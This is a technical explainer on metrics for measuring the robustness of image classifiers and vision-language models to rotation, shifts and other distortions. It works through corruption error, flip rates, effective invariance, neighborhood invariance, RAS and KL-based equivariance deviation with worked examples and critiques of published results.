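OpenAI and Google have since replaced GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the results for those two models cover only 560 images.

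The share of images affected at least once grows with the number of copies, so it isn't comparable between studies that use different numbers of copies. Comparing it with the share expected by chance shows whether failures cluster on certain images. If failures were spread at random, eight shifts with a 6 per cent chance of failure each would affect 39 per cent of images. The figure for Qwen2.5-VL-7B was 17 per cent, so the same images tend to fail repeatedly. Rosenfeld and colleagues found that models were far more likely to be right on stable images than on unstable ones.

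Across all 27 alterations, Qwen2.5-VL-7B changed its answer at least once on 36 per cent of images and GPT-4o on 93 per cent. But the 27 include copies with a misleading instruction, such as "Answer Yes", printed across the picture. These copies alone changed GPT-4o's answer on 92 per cent of images, so the 93 per cent figure is weak evidence about its geometric robustness.

The correct answers to some questions, such as whether a squirrel is climbing up, depend on the image's orientation. In a separate experiment with rotations through a full 360 degrees, Rosenfeld and colleagues separated these questions from the rest. Rotation changed the answers to them much more often, as it should, but it also changed a considerable number of the other answers.

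Saxena and colleagues measured accuracy instead. On MMBench, the strongest elastic distortion lowered the accuracy of their nine main models by 23 to 29 points. Flipping the image vertically lowered accuracy by 10.3 points on average, and flipping it horizontally lowered it by 6.9. Rotations of 5, 15 and 30 degrees did less damage and were never among the five most harmful distortions for any of the nine models on MMBench.

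They conclude that current models are "semantically strong but spatially fragile". The mirroring results are weaker evidence for this than they look, because the benchmark keeps every question and stored answer fixed. Mirroring reverses written text and swaps left and right, so a model that answers the new picture correctly may be marked wrong. Zou and colleagues were more careful about this in their training data, searching the questions for words such as "left", "top" and "clockwise" and rewarding consistency on only about 7,000 of 8,082 examples.

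### Corruption error and relative corruption error

A single accuracy drop measures the effect of one transformation at one strength. Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted scores that cover a range of strengths and account for some distortions being harder than others. They applied each distortion at five severities, added up the model's error rates (100 per cent minus accuracy), and divided by the same sum for a baseline model, AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012.

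Let E₁ to E₅ be the model's error rates at the five severities and B₁ to B₅ the baseline's. Then:

corruption error = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (B₁ + B₂ + B₃ + B₄ + B₅)

A value below 100 per cent means that the model makes fewer errors than the baseline on distorted images. The model may owe this entirely to being more accurate in general, so Hendrycks and Dietterich add a second score that removes the errors each model makes on clean, undistorted images. With E₀ and B₀ for the two clean error rates:

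relative corruption error = [(E₁ − E₀) + … + (E₅ − E₀)] / [(B₁ − B₀) + … + (B₅ − B₀)]

A rise in error equals the fall in accuracy, so relative corruption error is the model's total accuracy drop over the five severities divided by the baseline's. It has the same weakness as accuracy drop, because harmful and helpful flips cancel in both the numerator and the denominator.

An invented example shows how the two scores can disagree. All figures are percentages.

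| | Clean | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum of 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's error | 24 | 30 | 36 | 44 | 53 | 62 | 225 |
| Baseline's error | 43.5 | 50 | 56 | 62 | 69 | 76 | 313 |
| Model's rise | | 6 | 12 | 20 | 29 | 38 | 105 |
| Baseline's rise | | 6.5 | 12.5 | 18.5 | 25.5 | 32.5 | 95.5 |

The corruption error is 225/313, or 72 per cent, so the model makes fewer mistakes than the baseline. The relative corruption error is 105/95.5, or 110 per cent, so the model loses more accuracy than the baseline. The model is still the better choice for a buyer who needs correct answers on tilted images, because it is more accurate at every severity. The relative corruption error is more useful to a researcher who wants to know whether a new design loses less accuracy when images are tilted.

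Neither score is reliable on its own. For example, a classifier with an error rate of 60 per cent on clean images and at every corruption severity has a relative corruption error of zero, which is the ideal value.

Relative corruption error also penalises models that start out accurate, because their error can rise further. If a distortion destroyed the images completely, the model and the baseline in the example would both have an error of nearly 100 per cent. The model's error would have risen by 76 points and the baseline's by 56.5, giving a relative corruption error of 135 per cent even though both were equally useless. A value above 100 per cent at high severities may therefore reflect higher initial accuracy rather than greater sensitivity to the distortion.

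### Where to subtract the clean error

Hendrycks and Dietterich print the formula for relative corruption error without brackets around each difference, so a reader could add up the five error rates and then subtract the clean error only once. In the worked example, that reading gives (225 − 24) / (313 − 43.5), or 75 per cent, which reverses the result and makes the model seem to degrade less than the baseline.

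They report that AlexNet's average error under elastic distortion is 64.6 per cent, and that ResNet-50, a later convolutional network, has a corruption error of 85 per cent. ResNet-50's average error is therefore about 54.9 per cent. The clean error rates are 43.5 per cent for AlexNet and 23.9 per cent for ResNet-50.

- Subtracting the clean error at every severity gives (54.9 − 23.9) / (64.6 − 43.5), or about 147 per cent.
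- Subtracting it once from the sum of five gives about 90 per cent.

The published value is 146 per cent, which matches the first calculation apart from rounding. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) also gives the formula with the brackets. Readers can repeat this test on any published relative corruption error if the paper gives the underlying error rates.

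### How much geometry ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P contain

Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C to go with these scores. It applies 15 distortions to ImageNet test photographs, each at five severities:

| Group | Distortions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic, pixelation, JPEG compression |

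Of the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C, only elastic distortion is geometric, meaning that it moves parts of the picture while leaving their appearance largely unchanged. The usual headline figure averages all 15, so elastic distortion contributes one fifteenth of it. A good average is therefore almost no evidence of robustness to rotation, shifts or rescaling.

An average over all corruptions can also hide a weakness to geometric ones. ResNet-50's mean relative corruption error is 105 per cent, close to AlexNet's 100, so Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness itself had barely changed between the two networks. But on elastic distortion, ResNet-50's relative error is 146 per cent, its highest for any of the 15 corruptions. The distortion raised ResNet-50's error by about 31 percentage points, compared with 21 for AlexNet.

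The companion set, ImageNet-P, is more useful for geometry. Four of its ten kinds of gentle change are geometric: translation, rotation, tilt (a slight turn in three dimensions) and scale. Each photograph becomes a short sequence of more than 30 frames. In the translation sequences, for example, the picture slides sideways one pixel at a time. The overview table in the survey by Wang and colleagues lists the wrong distortions for ImageNet-P and leaves out all four geometric ones, so the original paper is a better source.

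The score for ImageNet-P doesn't need labels. For the geometric sequences, it starts from the flip probability, which is the share of neighbouring frames on which the predicted class differs. Dividing this by AlexNet's flip probability gives what Hendrycks and Dietterich call the Flip Rate. Because this is a ratio, a reader has to multiply it by AlexNet's figure to find out how often the predictions changed:

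| Change | AlexNet's flip probability | ResNet-50's Flip Rate | ResNet-50's flip probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 11.0% | 44% | 4.8% |
| Rotation | 13.1% | 52% | 6.8% |
| Tilt | 7.1% | 57% | 4.0% |
| Scale | 23.5% | 48% | 11.3% |

ResNet-50 was about twice as stable as AlexNet under these gentle changes, but it lost more accuracy under elastic distortion. A developer could report either result as the network's "geometric robustness".

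Comparing neighbouring frames can also understate how often predictions differ from the original one. If a model labels the first 15 frames of a 31-frame sequence "cow" and the remaining 16 "horse", only one of the 30 neighbouring pairs differs. The flip probability is then about 3 per cent, although more than half of the frames have a different label from the first. These figures are therefore not comparable with flip rates that compare every copy with the original.

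### Building a geometric version with five severities

A tester who wants a relative corruption error for rotation, shifts or rescaling has to create the five severities. One possible set is:

| Severity | Rotation, either way | Shift, as a share of image width | Size of the picture within the frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5° | 2% | 95% |
| 2 | 10° | 4% | 90% |
| 3 | 15° | 6% | 80% |
| 4 | 20° | 8% | 70% |
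| 5 | 30° | 10% | 60% |

The tester should adapt the values to the intended use and fix them before seeing any results. Each column needs its own score, because combining a rotation and a shift in one image would make it impossible to tell which caused an error.

The model and the baseline must receive identical images. Saxena and colleagues ensure this by deriving the random settings for each image from its number in the dataset. The clean images should also go through the same processing as the distorted ones, including any black canvas or file compression. Otherwise, the score will include the effect of that processing. ImageNet-C stores its images as lightly compressed JPEGs, so all its distortions include a little compression damage.

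Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the test distortions, and to say so clearly if they do. They supply four extra distortions for tuning, so that the main 15 are kept for the final test. A geometric benchmark could likewise reserve one transformation, such as shearing, for tuning.

The tester needs to check that the severities are in order of difficulty. Saxena and colleagues compared the accuracy drops at low, middle and high severity for each model and distortion. The drop failed to grow steadily with severity in 30 per cent of cases on MMBench and 56 per cent on MMMU-Pro. They attribute these reversals to the models, because the distorted images were the same in every run. But the drops also depend on which questions were sampled, so when two drops differ by less than a point, a different sample might reverse their order.

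Some transformations have no order of severity. A half-turn is not a stronger version of a quarter-turn, and it may reduce accuracy less, for instance with playing cards, which look nearly the same upside down. In such cases it is better to report the accuracy drop for each angle than to add the drops together.

### Dependence on the baseline

Corruption error and relative corruption error can only be interpreted if the baseline is named. If the baseline in the worked example were a more robust network, with an error of 30 per cent on clean images and 33, 36, 40, 45 and 51 per cent on corrupted ones, the same model's corruption error would rise from 72 to 110 per cent, and its relative corruption error from 110 to 191 per cent.

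For a single distortion, changing the baseline rescales every model's score by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. When the tester averages over several distortions, the ranking can change. The example below gives the average rise in error for two models, A and B, and two possible baselines.

| | Rotation | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 8 points | 16 points |
| Model B | 12 points | 10 points |
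| Baseline X | 10 points | 20 points |
| Baseline Y | 20 points | 10 points |

With baseline X, model A scores 80 per cent on both distortions, while model B scores 120 and 50, an average of 85, so model A looks more robust. With baseline Y, model A scores 40 and 160, an average of 100, while model B scores 60 and 100, an average of 80, so model B looks more robust, though neither model has changed. Dividing by the baseline gives more weight to distortions that the baseline handles well.

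Recent work often uses baselines other than AlexNet. Saxena and colleagues use the model with the lowest clean accuracy on each benchmark, which is Gemma-3-12B for MMBench and Molmo2-8B for MMMU-Pro. InternVL3.5-14B has a mean corruption error of 92 per cent on MMBench and 85 per cent on MMMU-Pro. We can't tell from these figures on which benchmark the model is more robust, because each is relative to a different baseline.

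### Small denominators

Relative corruption error becomes unstable when the baseline loses little accuracy, because that loss is the denominator. The error of AlexNet, the baseline, rises by 45 points on average under Gaussian noise but by only 17 under JPEG compression. SqueezeNet, a compact network about as accurate as AlexNet on clean images, has a relative corruption error of 229 per cent for JPEG compression. Its error rose by roughly 40 points, a real weakness, but the same rise under Gaussian noise would have given a score below 90 per cent.

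Geometric tests are especially prone to this problem because small rotations and shifts often raise error only slightly. If the baseline's error rises by 1 point and the model's by 3, the relative corruption error is 300 per cent, and a few more or fewer misclassified images could halve or double it. If the baseline does slightly better on the transformed images, the denominator is negative and the score has no sensible meaning. If the baseline is exactly invariant to quarter-turns, its error does not rise on them and the score is undefined. Reporting both rises in points alongside the ratio lets readers spot all of these cases.

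*VLM-RobustBench* also defines a "Relative Corruption Error", but without a baseline model. It divides the accuracy drop by the visual gain, which is the model's accuracy with the image minus its accuracy with only the question. For Qwen3-VL-4B, the visual gain is 48.2 points on MMBench but only 7.1 on MMMU-Pro. The strongest elastic distortion lowered accuracy by 25.8 points on MMBench, which gives a Relative Corruption Error of 54 per cent. On MMMU-Pro it lowered accuracy by only 7.4 points, but the error was 104 per cent. Saxena and colleagues describe values above 100 per cent as a sign of "truly adversarial" distortions, because the model does worse with the distorted image than with no image, although here the difference is 0.3 points.

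## Effective invariance, a score for confident agreement

Deng and colleagues designed effective invariance (EI) to compare models without labels. Unlike the flip rate, EI also accounts for the model's confidence.

### Computing EI

Take one image and one transformed copy. Let p be the model's confidence on the original and q its confidence on the copy. Then:

- EI = √(p × q) if the predicted class is the same
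- EI = 0 if the predicted class is different

The square root of the product is the geometric mean, which is closer to the lower value than the ordinary average. Confidences of 0.9 and 0.4 have a geometric mean of 0.60 and an ordinary average of 0.65. The choice matters little in practice, since Deng and colleagues mention in the first version of their paper that the ordinary average had a similar effect.

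For rotation, Deng and colleagues use turns of 90, 180 and 270 degrees, which need no interpolation. The tester computes EI for every image at one angle and averages over the images, then does the same for the other two angles and averages the three results. Here is the calculation for two photographs:

| | Upright | 90° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph 1 | cow, 0.84 | cow, 0.51 | cow, 0.60 | horse, 0.60 |
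| EI | | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Photograph 2 | horse, 0.95 | horse, 0.90 | horse, 0.80 | horse, 0.90 |
| EI | | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Average EI | | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.46 |

The rotation EI is the average of the last row, 0.68. It combines how often the prediction stayed the same (five of the six pairs) with the average EI on those five pairs (0.82). A reader can't recover these two numbers from the final score alone. A model could score 0.72 with 90 per cent agreement at a confidence of 0.80, or with 80 per cent agreement at 0.90, but in the second case its prediction would change twice as often.

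EI also depends on which image counts as the original. Suppose a model labels the upright image "cow" and the other three rotations "horse". All three comparisons with the upright image score zero, but if the file had been stored sideways, the labels would have matched in two of the three comparisons. This matters most for aerial images, where the choice of original is arbitrary.

### Where EI and Jensen–Shannon divergence disagree

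Before EI, researchers often measured stability by the distance between the two sets of probabilities. One such distance, Jensen–Shannon divergence, is the mean KL divergence of the two distributions from their average. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and about 0.69 if they do not overlap, so a low value indicates stability.

Deng and colleagues illustrate the difference with four pairs of predictions over four classes:

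| Predicted class | Confidence | Jensen–Shannon divergence | EI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | High | 0.076 | 0.630 |
| Same | Low | 0.019 | 0.112 |
| Different | High | 0.665 | 0 |
| Different | Low | 0.029 | 0 |

The printed EI values don't fit the definition. With four classes, the top class always has a probability of at least 0.25, so two agreeing predictions can't have an EI below 0.25. The figures appear to be p × q without the square root. If so, the true values are about 0.79 and 0.33, and their order is unchanged.

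The two measures rank the first two rows differently. The unsure pair is more stable by divergence because its probabilities moved less, but the confident pair has the higher EI. The measures also differ on the last row, where the predicted class changed but the divergence is lower than for the confident pair that agreed.

Deng and colleagues count both as errors of Jensen–Shannon divergence. The criticism is fair for the last row if people act on the predicted class, but it is less convincing for the first two. If invariance means that the output stays the same, the unsure pair is the more invariant one. EI measures a narrower property, confident agreement.

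### The 2022 correlation study

Deng and colleagues then tested whether models with a high EI are also more accurate. They collected 150 ImageNet classifiers. Of these, 100 were trained only on ImageNet, 15 were also trained on large collections of unlabelled photographs, and 35 were first trained on much larger datasets. The eight test sets were the standard ImageNet test photographs, three newly collected versions of them, and sets of sketches, artistic renditions, blurred photographs and photographs that an earlier network had misclassified.

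They report two correlations. Pearson's r measures how closely the points follow a straight line, and Spearman's ρ measures how well one quantity ranks the models by the other. Both are 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation. For r, they put accuracy on a logit scale, which stretches differences near 0 and 100 per cent.

Across the six test sets in the main figure, Pearson's r between rotation EI and accuracy ranged from 0.915 on sketches to 0.938 on one of the newly collected sets, and Spearman's ρ ranged from 0.846 to 0.943. On the photographs chosen to be hard, r was 0.910 but ρ fell to 0.778. The relation also held for 90 classifiers of tiny CIFAR-10 images, with both correlations above 0.90.

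A second experiment tested each of three networks across the distorted test sets of ImageNet-C. For each network, accuracy and rotation EI rose and fell together, with r between 0.938 and 0.954. Someone monitoring a deployed model could therefore treat a falling EI as a warning that accuracy is falling too. But this is an easy case, because all the ImageNet-C sets are distorted copies of the same photographs, and a distortion like heavy blur lowers confidence, agreement and accuracy together.

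### How much the confidence term adds

The *Supplementary Document for On the Strong Correlation Between Model Generalization and Invariance* compares EI with simpler measures. One is consistency, the share of pairs with the same predicted class (one minus the flip rate). Another scores agreeing pairs higher the closer their two confidences are, even if both are low. The table shows each measure's rank correlation with accuracy under rotation, including the Jensen–Shannon results from the main paper.

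| Test set | Jensen–Shannon | Plain consistency | Consistency with similar confidence | EI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard photographs | −0.905 | 0.973 | 0.980 | 0.927 |
| Renditions | −0.172 | 0.870 | 0.856 | 0.846 |
| Sketches | +0.148 | 0.801 | 0.745 | 0.897 |
| Hard photographs | −0.257 | 0.765 | 0.722 | 0.778 |

Low divergence indicates stability, so a useful measure would have a value close to −1 in the first column. Jensen–Shannon divergence does so only on the standard photographs. Deng and colleagues explain that models often assign nearly equal probabilities to all classes on difficult images. Two such distributions have low divergence, so an uncertain model looks stable.

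The evidence for EI over plain consistency is more mixed. Plain consistency ranks the models better on the standard photographs and slightly better on renditions, while EI is clearly better on sketches and barely better on the hard photographs. EI does better on all three CIFAR-10 test sets, with rank correlations of 0.934, 0.927 and 0.905, compared with 0.848, 0.787 and 0.637 for plain consistency. But the measure that rewards similar confidence without rewarding high confidence does nearly as well as EI on these sets, with correlations of 0.934, 0.910 and 0.883.

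The supplement also reports weak correlations for accuracy difference on the three harder ImageNet sets. The four rank correlations for accuracy difference are −0.904, −0.172, −0.147 and −0.257, nearly the same as those in the Jensen–Shannon column except that one has the opposite sign. One set of results may have been plotted twice, so these numbers are poor evidence against accuracy difference.

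The most revealing comparison is between EI and confidence alone. A model's average confidence also correlates strongly with its accuracy, although the first version of Deng and colleagues' paper said it does not. *What Does Softmax Probability Tell Us about Classifiers Ranking* (Tu, Deng and colleagues, 2024), which shares two authors with that paper, reports a rank correlation of 0.829 between average confidence and accuracy on the renditions. EI reached 0.846 on the same images with a different set of models. Average confidence involves no rotated images, so a large part of EI's success at predicting accuracy may have nothing to do with rotation.

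Confidence predicts accuracy by itself, so mixing it into almost any score could raise that score's correlation with accuracy. This weakens the argument for EI as a measure of invariance, because Deng and colleagues treat a stronger correlation with accuracy as a sign that a measure captures invariance better.

### The dispute over calibration

Deng and colleagues hold that a model should count as highly invariant only if it is "highly confident in predicting the same class". Confidence matters because, when the top two classes are nearly tied, the model may predict the same class for both images by luck. But EI uses only the top probability, so it can't distinguish a near-tie of 0.41 and 0.40 from a prediction of 0.41 with every other class below 0.05. Tu and colleagues also tested the gap between the top two probabilities, which does distinguish these cases.

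Hendrycks and Dietterich, by contrast, left predicted probabilities out of their ImageNet-P scores because models differ in calibration, so two models with the same confidence can have different accuracies.

The softmax temperature shows how much this matters. The software divides the raw scores by the temperature before applying softmax. Lowering it pushes the top probability towards 1 but never changes which class is on top.

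Suppose a classifier with two classes gives an image and its rotated copy the same label, each time with a confidence of 0.60. The EI is 0.60. Halving the temperature has the effect of squaring each probability and rescaling them to add up to one:

0.60² / (0.60² + 0.40²) = 0.36 / 0.52 = 0.69

The EI rises from 0.60 to 0.69, although no prediction has changed. Lowering the temperature further would bring this pair's EI arbitrarily close to 1. Over a whole test set, EI would approach one minus the flip rate.

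Temperature can also reverse a comparison. Suppose two such classifiers always predict with the same confidence:

| | Agreement | Confidence | EI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Model B | 80% | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| Model A at half the temperature | 90% | 0.84 | 0.76 |

Model B's predictions change twice as often as model A's, yet model B looks more invariant at first. After an adjustment that doesn't change any of model A's predictions, model A looks more invariant.

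Other stability measures have the same weakness in a different form. *On Making SE(2)-Invariant Networks Optimal* (2026) measures consistency under rotation as the distance between the raw scores for the upright and rotated images, where a low distance means the model is stable. Doubling all the raw scores, which changes the probabilities just as halving the temperature does, also doubles this distance. The model then looks less stable by this measure but more stable by EI, which rises.

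A tester can reduce the problem by calibrating each model before computing EI, using labelled images to set its temperature so that its confidence matches its accuracy. This helps only if the calibration holds on the test images. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) examined networks that learn a broad class from some of its subtypes and are then tested on others, as if a network had learned "dog" from a few breeds. Pretraining on ImageNet made the classifiers less overconfident on the new subtypes, but did not make them well calibrated.

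The flip rate doesn't depend on temperature, so a report that gives an EI should also give the flip rate. If two models have similar flip rates but different EIs, the difference in EI comes from their confidence.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

EI is part of a wider effort to estimate a model's accuracy on unlabelled images. A year earlier, the same three researchers had tried another method in *What Does Rotation Prediction Tell Us about Classifier Accuracy* (2021). They found that a network's accuracy at predicting how far an image had been rotated correlated with its accuracy at naming the object (r > 0.88).

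The measure most similar to EI is neighborhood invariance. In *Predicting Out-of-Domain Generalization with Neighborhood Invariance*, Ng, Hulkund and colleagues (2022) make ten altered copies of each image and find the class the model predicts most often across the copies and the original. The score is the share of these eleven versions that receive that class. It doesn't depend on the model's confidence, and the original counts the same as each copy.

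They compared it with average thresholded confidence (ATC), which relies on confidence alone. If a model gets 80 per cent of a set of labelled images right, the tester sets a threshold that 80 per cent of its confidences on those images exceed. If only 65 per cent of its confidences on new images exceed that threshold, ATC estimates its accuracy on them as 65 per cent.

On ordinary shifts away from ImageNet, the two methods ranked models about equally well. On photographs chosen to be hard, neighborhood invariance did much better, with a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.59, against 0.25 or less for two versions of ATC. Ng and colleagues attribute such failures to poor calibration far from the training data.

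Neighborhood invariance has limits too. On sets of digits, the correlation was −0.32 when copies were made by mirroring and cropping, because these changes can make a digit unreadable. With small shifts, it was 0.67. In an artificial task, the correlation fell to about zero and then turned negative as the test data moved away from the training data. The results for ATC were almost identical. Ng and colleagues also point out that a model that assigns every image the same class would have a perfect score.

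### Failure under spurious correlations

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the most demanding comparison so far. It tested ten label-free methods on 29 datasets with 1,444 trained models. The methods included neighborhood invariance and ATC, but not EI. The table shows their rank correlations with true accuracy on seven of the datasets.

| Dataset | What differs from the training data | Neighborhood invariance | ATC |
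|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | Artificial distortions | 0.790 | 0.933 |
| ImageNet-V2 | Newly collected photographs | 0.845 | 0.993 |
| ImageNet-R | Artistic renditions | 0.859 | 0.742 |
| ObjectNet | Unusual views of objects | 0.875 | 0.794 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on land | −0.194 | 0.219 |
| CelebA | Blond men | 0.027 | 0.392 |
| CheXpert | Chest X-rays of ill women | −0.786 | 0.052 |

The last three datasets contain spurious correlations, and the test uses the group of images where the correlation does not hold. For example, most waterbirds in the training data appear over water, so a model that relies on the background will classify a waterbird on land as a landbird. Both methods do well on the first four datasets and fail on these three.

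With only 30 models per dataset, −0.194 and 0.027 are compatible with no relation. The CheXpert result is worse than no relation, because someone who chose the most stable model there would tend to get one of the least accurate for ill women.

Yu and colleagues suggest that overconfidence is the cause. Most blond people in CelebA's training data are women, so models label blond men "not blond" with high confidence, and a score that rewards confidence can't correct for this.

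To test whether spurious correlations were responsible, the researchers ran five of the methods separately on each of the seven object categories in PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. These categories also form subgroups, but without a strong spurious correlation. Neighborhood invariance worked in all seven, with correlations from 0.76 to 0.85. This supports the explanation, although PACS also differs from the other datasets in other ways. A cleaner test would vary the strength of the spurious correlation within a single dataset.

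No method was reliable on all three datasets. Difference of confidences, which compares average confidence on new and familiar images, scored 0.825 on Waterbirds but −0.752 on CheXpert. Nobody seems to have tested EI on these datasets. EI combines agreement with confidence, and the methods that rely on either one failed, so there is little reason to expect it to succeed.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) describes neighborhood invariance as robust in unfamiliar settings "where other methods fail". This matches the results of Ng and colleagues, but not those on Waterbirds, CelebA and CheXpert.

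### From many models to one

Even where the correlation is strong, a high EI does not guarantee that an individual model is accurate, because single models can lie far from the group trend. If the 150 models are normally distributed around the trend, a rank correlation of 0.846 means that EI ranks about one pair in six in the wrong order. These errors will be more common among models of similar accuracy, which are the ones a buyer is most likely to be comparing.

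The study's wide range of models, from small, old networks to very large recent ones, also strengthens the correlation. A bigger training set can improve both stability and accuracy, so the two may rise together without one causing the other. Making a particular model more stable under rotation won't necessarily make it more accurate.

Deng and colleagues found that, on the hard photographs, 14 versions of ResNet-50 trained on heavily altered images departed from the trend, while three versions trained on additional real photographs followed it.

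Deng and colleagues also warn that networks with built-in rotation invariance may not follow the trend. The definition of EI explains why. If a network gives exactly the same output for all four quarter-turns, then p equals q on every pair and EI equals the confidence. A rotation test then adds no information about the model beyond its confidence on upright images. Such networks are common in work on aerial photographs, where people are especially likely to ask for a rotation score.

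An EI of 0.75 also can't be converted into an accuracy on its own. The conversion requires a line fitted to models or test sets with known accuracy, and that line is trustworthy only if the new model and images resemble those used to fit it.

### Bench-C and the Robustness Alignment Score

A newer measure uses confidence together with labels. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Corruption Robustness of LVLMs*, introduced the Robustness Alignment Score (RAS) for vision-language models that answer multiple-choice questions. It combines two changes between the original and the distorted image:

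- **Calibration shift (ΔC)** is the change in the gap between confidence and correctness. The gap is one minus the confidence for a right answer, and the confidence itself for a wrong one.
- **Uncertainty shift (ΔS)** is the change in how evenly the probabilities spread over the options, on a scale from 0 (all on one option) to 1 (perfectly even).

The score is −ΔC minus a penalty. The penalty is the product of the change in the gap and the change in the model's certainty when both increase, which Sui and colleagues call overconfidence, or when both decrease, which is hesitation. Otherwise, there is no penalty. The score runs from −2 to 1, and higher is better.

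Suppose a model answers a four-option question correctly with a confidence of 0.8, which is 0.2 short of full confidence. After distortion, it gives a wrong answer. In both cases, the remaining probability is spread evenly over the other three options.

| Confidence in the wrong answer | ΔC | ΔS | Penalty | RAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +0.7 | −0.21 | 0.14 | −0.84 |
| 0.5 | +0.3 | +0.38 | 0 | −0.30 |

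These two failures count equally in accuracy drop, and both have an EI of zero. RAS scores the confident mistake as much worse, which is useful if people tend to trust confident answers, but it requires labeled images. Because RAS measures only changes, a model that gives the same wrong answer with the same probabilities before and after distortion scores 0, just like one that is consistently right.

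Sui and colleagues built their benchmark, Bench-C, from 849 questions on which distortion tended to change the answers of three small models. They applied 19 distortions at five severities. As in ImageNet-C, elastic distortion is the only geometric one, so Bench-C does not test rotation or shifts. Averaged over the models, elastic distortion and blur did the most damage.

They tested 13 models and concluded that RAS and accuracy change "are not highly consistent". For example, Falcon2-VLM lost the least accuracy but ranked third on RAS, while mPLUG-Owl3 rose from third on accuracy change to first on RAS. Across all 13 models, though, the two rankings are much closer. Eight models have the same rank on both measures, none moves by more than two places, and the rank correlation is 0.96.

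RAS is more informative when slight distortion appears to help. Light spatter, for example, raised the accuracy of the model Idefics3-Llama3 from 56.0 to 56.7 per cent. In every such case that Sui and colleagues found, RAS was negative, meaning that confidence matched correctness less well even though accuracy had improved.

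## KL-based equivariance deviation, a score for spread across an orbit

EI compares an original with one copy at a time and uses only the confidence. Softmax G-EED, which is based on KL divergence, compares all the predictions in an orbit with their mean and uses the probabilities of every class.

### KL divergence

KL divergence measures how badly one probability distribution, Q, stands in for another, P. For each class, take the logarithm of P's probability divided by Q's. Then average these logarithms, using P's probabilities as weights:

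KL(P‖Q) = sum over classes of P(class) × ln[P(class) / Q(class)]

The result is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and dividing by 0.693 converts nats to bits.

Suppose P gives cow 0.9 and horse 0.1, while Q gives each 0.5. Then:

KL(P‖Q) = 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats

Swapping P and Q gives 0.511 nats. KL divergence is therefore not a distance in the strict sense, and a report that uses it has to state the order. KL divergence also has no upper limit. If Q gives a class zero probability and P does not, it is infinite.

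### The general formula

Kvinge and colleagues defined a family of scores, all with the same form:

G-EED = average over images x and transformations g of m( f(gx), g f̂(x) )

Here gx is the transformed image and f(gx) is the model's output on it. The term g f̂(x) is the output an equivariant model would give, and m is a distance measure that the tester chooses. A higher score means less equivariance.

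The reference output f̂(x) is the model's average output over those transformations that should leave the output unchanged. Which ones these are depends on the task. With the four quarter-turns of C4, for instance:

- **Naming an animal.** No rotation should change the output, so the reference is the mean prediction over the whole orbit.
- **Drawing a bounding box.** Every rotation except the turn of 0 degrees should move the box, so the reference is simply the output on the original image.
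- **Deciding whether stripes are horizontal or vertical.** A half-turn should change nothing, so the reference averages the original and the half-turn. A quarter-turn should swap the two probabilities, so the tester swaps them in the reference before comparing.

Kvinge and colleagues prove that the score, taken over the whole data distribution, is zero exactly when the model is equivariant, apart from a set of images with zero probability. The proof requires m to be a true distance and every transformation except the identity to change some outputs. Softmax G-EED meets neither condition, because KL divergence is not a true distance and rotations should not change class probabilities. A softmax score of zero still means that all predictions in the orbit are the same, because KL divergence is zero only for identical distributions, so each prediction must equal the orbit's mean.

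### A worked example with four rotations

For a classifier, the formula becomes:

softmax G-EED = average over images x and transformations g of KL( prediction on gx ‖ mean prediction over the orbit of x )

Suppose a classifier with two classes, cow and horse, gives these predictions for one photograph:

| Rotation | Cow | Horse | KL divergence from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.116 |
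| 90° | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.087 |
| 180° | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.116 |
| 270° | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.087 |
| Mean | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.102 |

The deviation for this photograph is 0.102 nats. The tester repeats the calculation for every photograph and averages the results.

Unlike EI, the deviation doesn't depend on which image counts as the original if the transformations form an exact group. It would still be 0.102 if the file had been stored sideways.

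### The link to Jensen–Shannon divergence

For a single image, this average is the Jensen–Shannon divergence of the orbit's predictions, generalised from two distributions to any number. *Properties of Classical and Quantum Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2008) gives the identity:

average KL divergence from the mean = entropy of the mean − average entropy

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. It is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. The identity follows from splitting each logarithm of a ratio into a difference of two logarithms. When averaged, the terms with the individual predictions give minus the average entropy, and the terms with the mean prediction give the entropy of the mean prediction.

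In the example, the mean (0.7, 0.3) has an entropy of 0.611. The predictions have entropies of 0.325 and 0.693, which average 0.509. The difference is again 0.102.

If someone picks one of the four rotations at random, draws a class from the model's predicted distribution for the rotated image, and reveals only the class, then by this identity the deviation is the average amount of information the class gives about the rotation. It is zero if the predictions don't depend on the rotation.

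The deviation can't exceed ln n, where n is the number of transformations. The mean of the n predictions gives every class at least 1/n of the probability that any single prediction gives it, so the ratio inside the logarithm of the KL divergence is at most n. The limit is 1.39 nats for four rotations and 2.08 nats for eight.

To reach the limit, the model would have to predict a different class with full confidence for every rotation. The number of classes also sets a limit, because the entropy of the mean can't exceed the logarithm of the number of classes. With two classes the maximum is 0.693 nats, so the deviation for the photograph in the example is about 15 per cent of the maximum.

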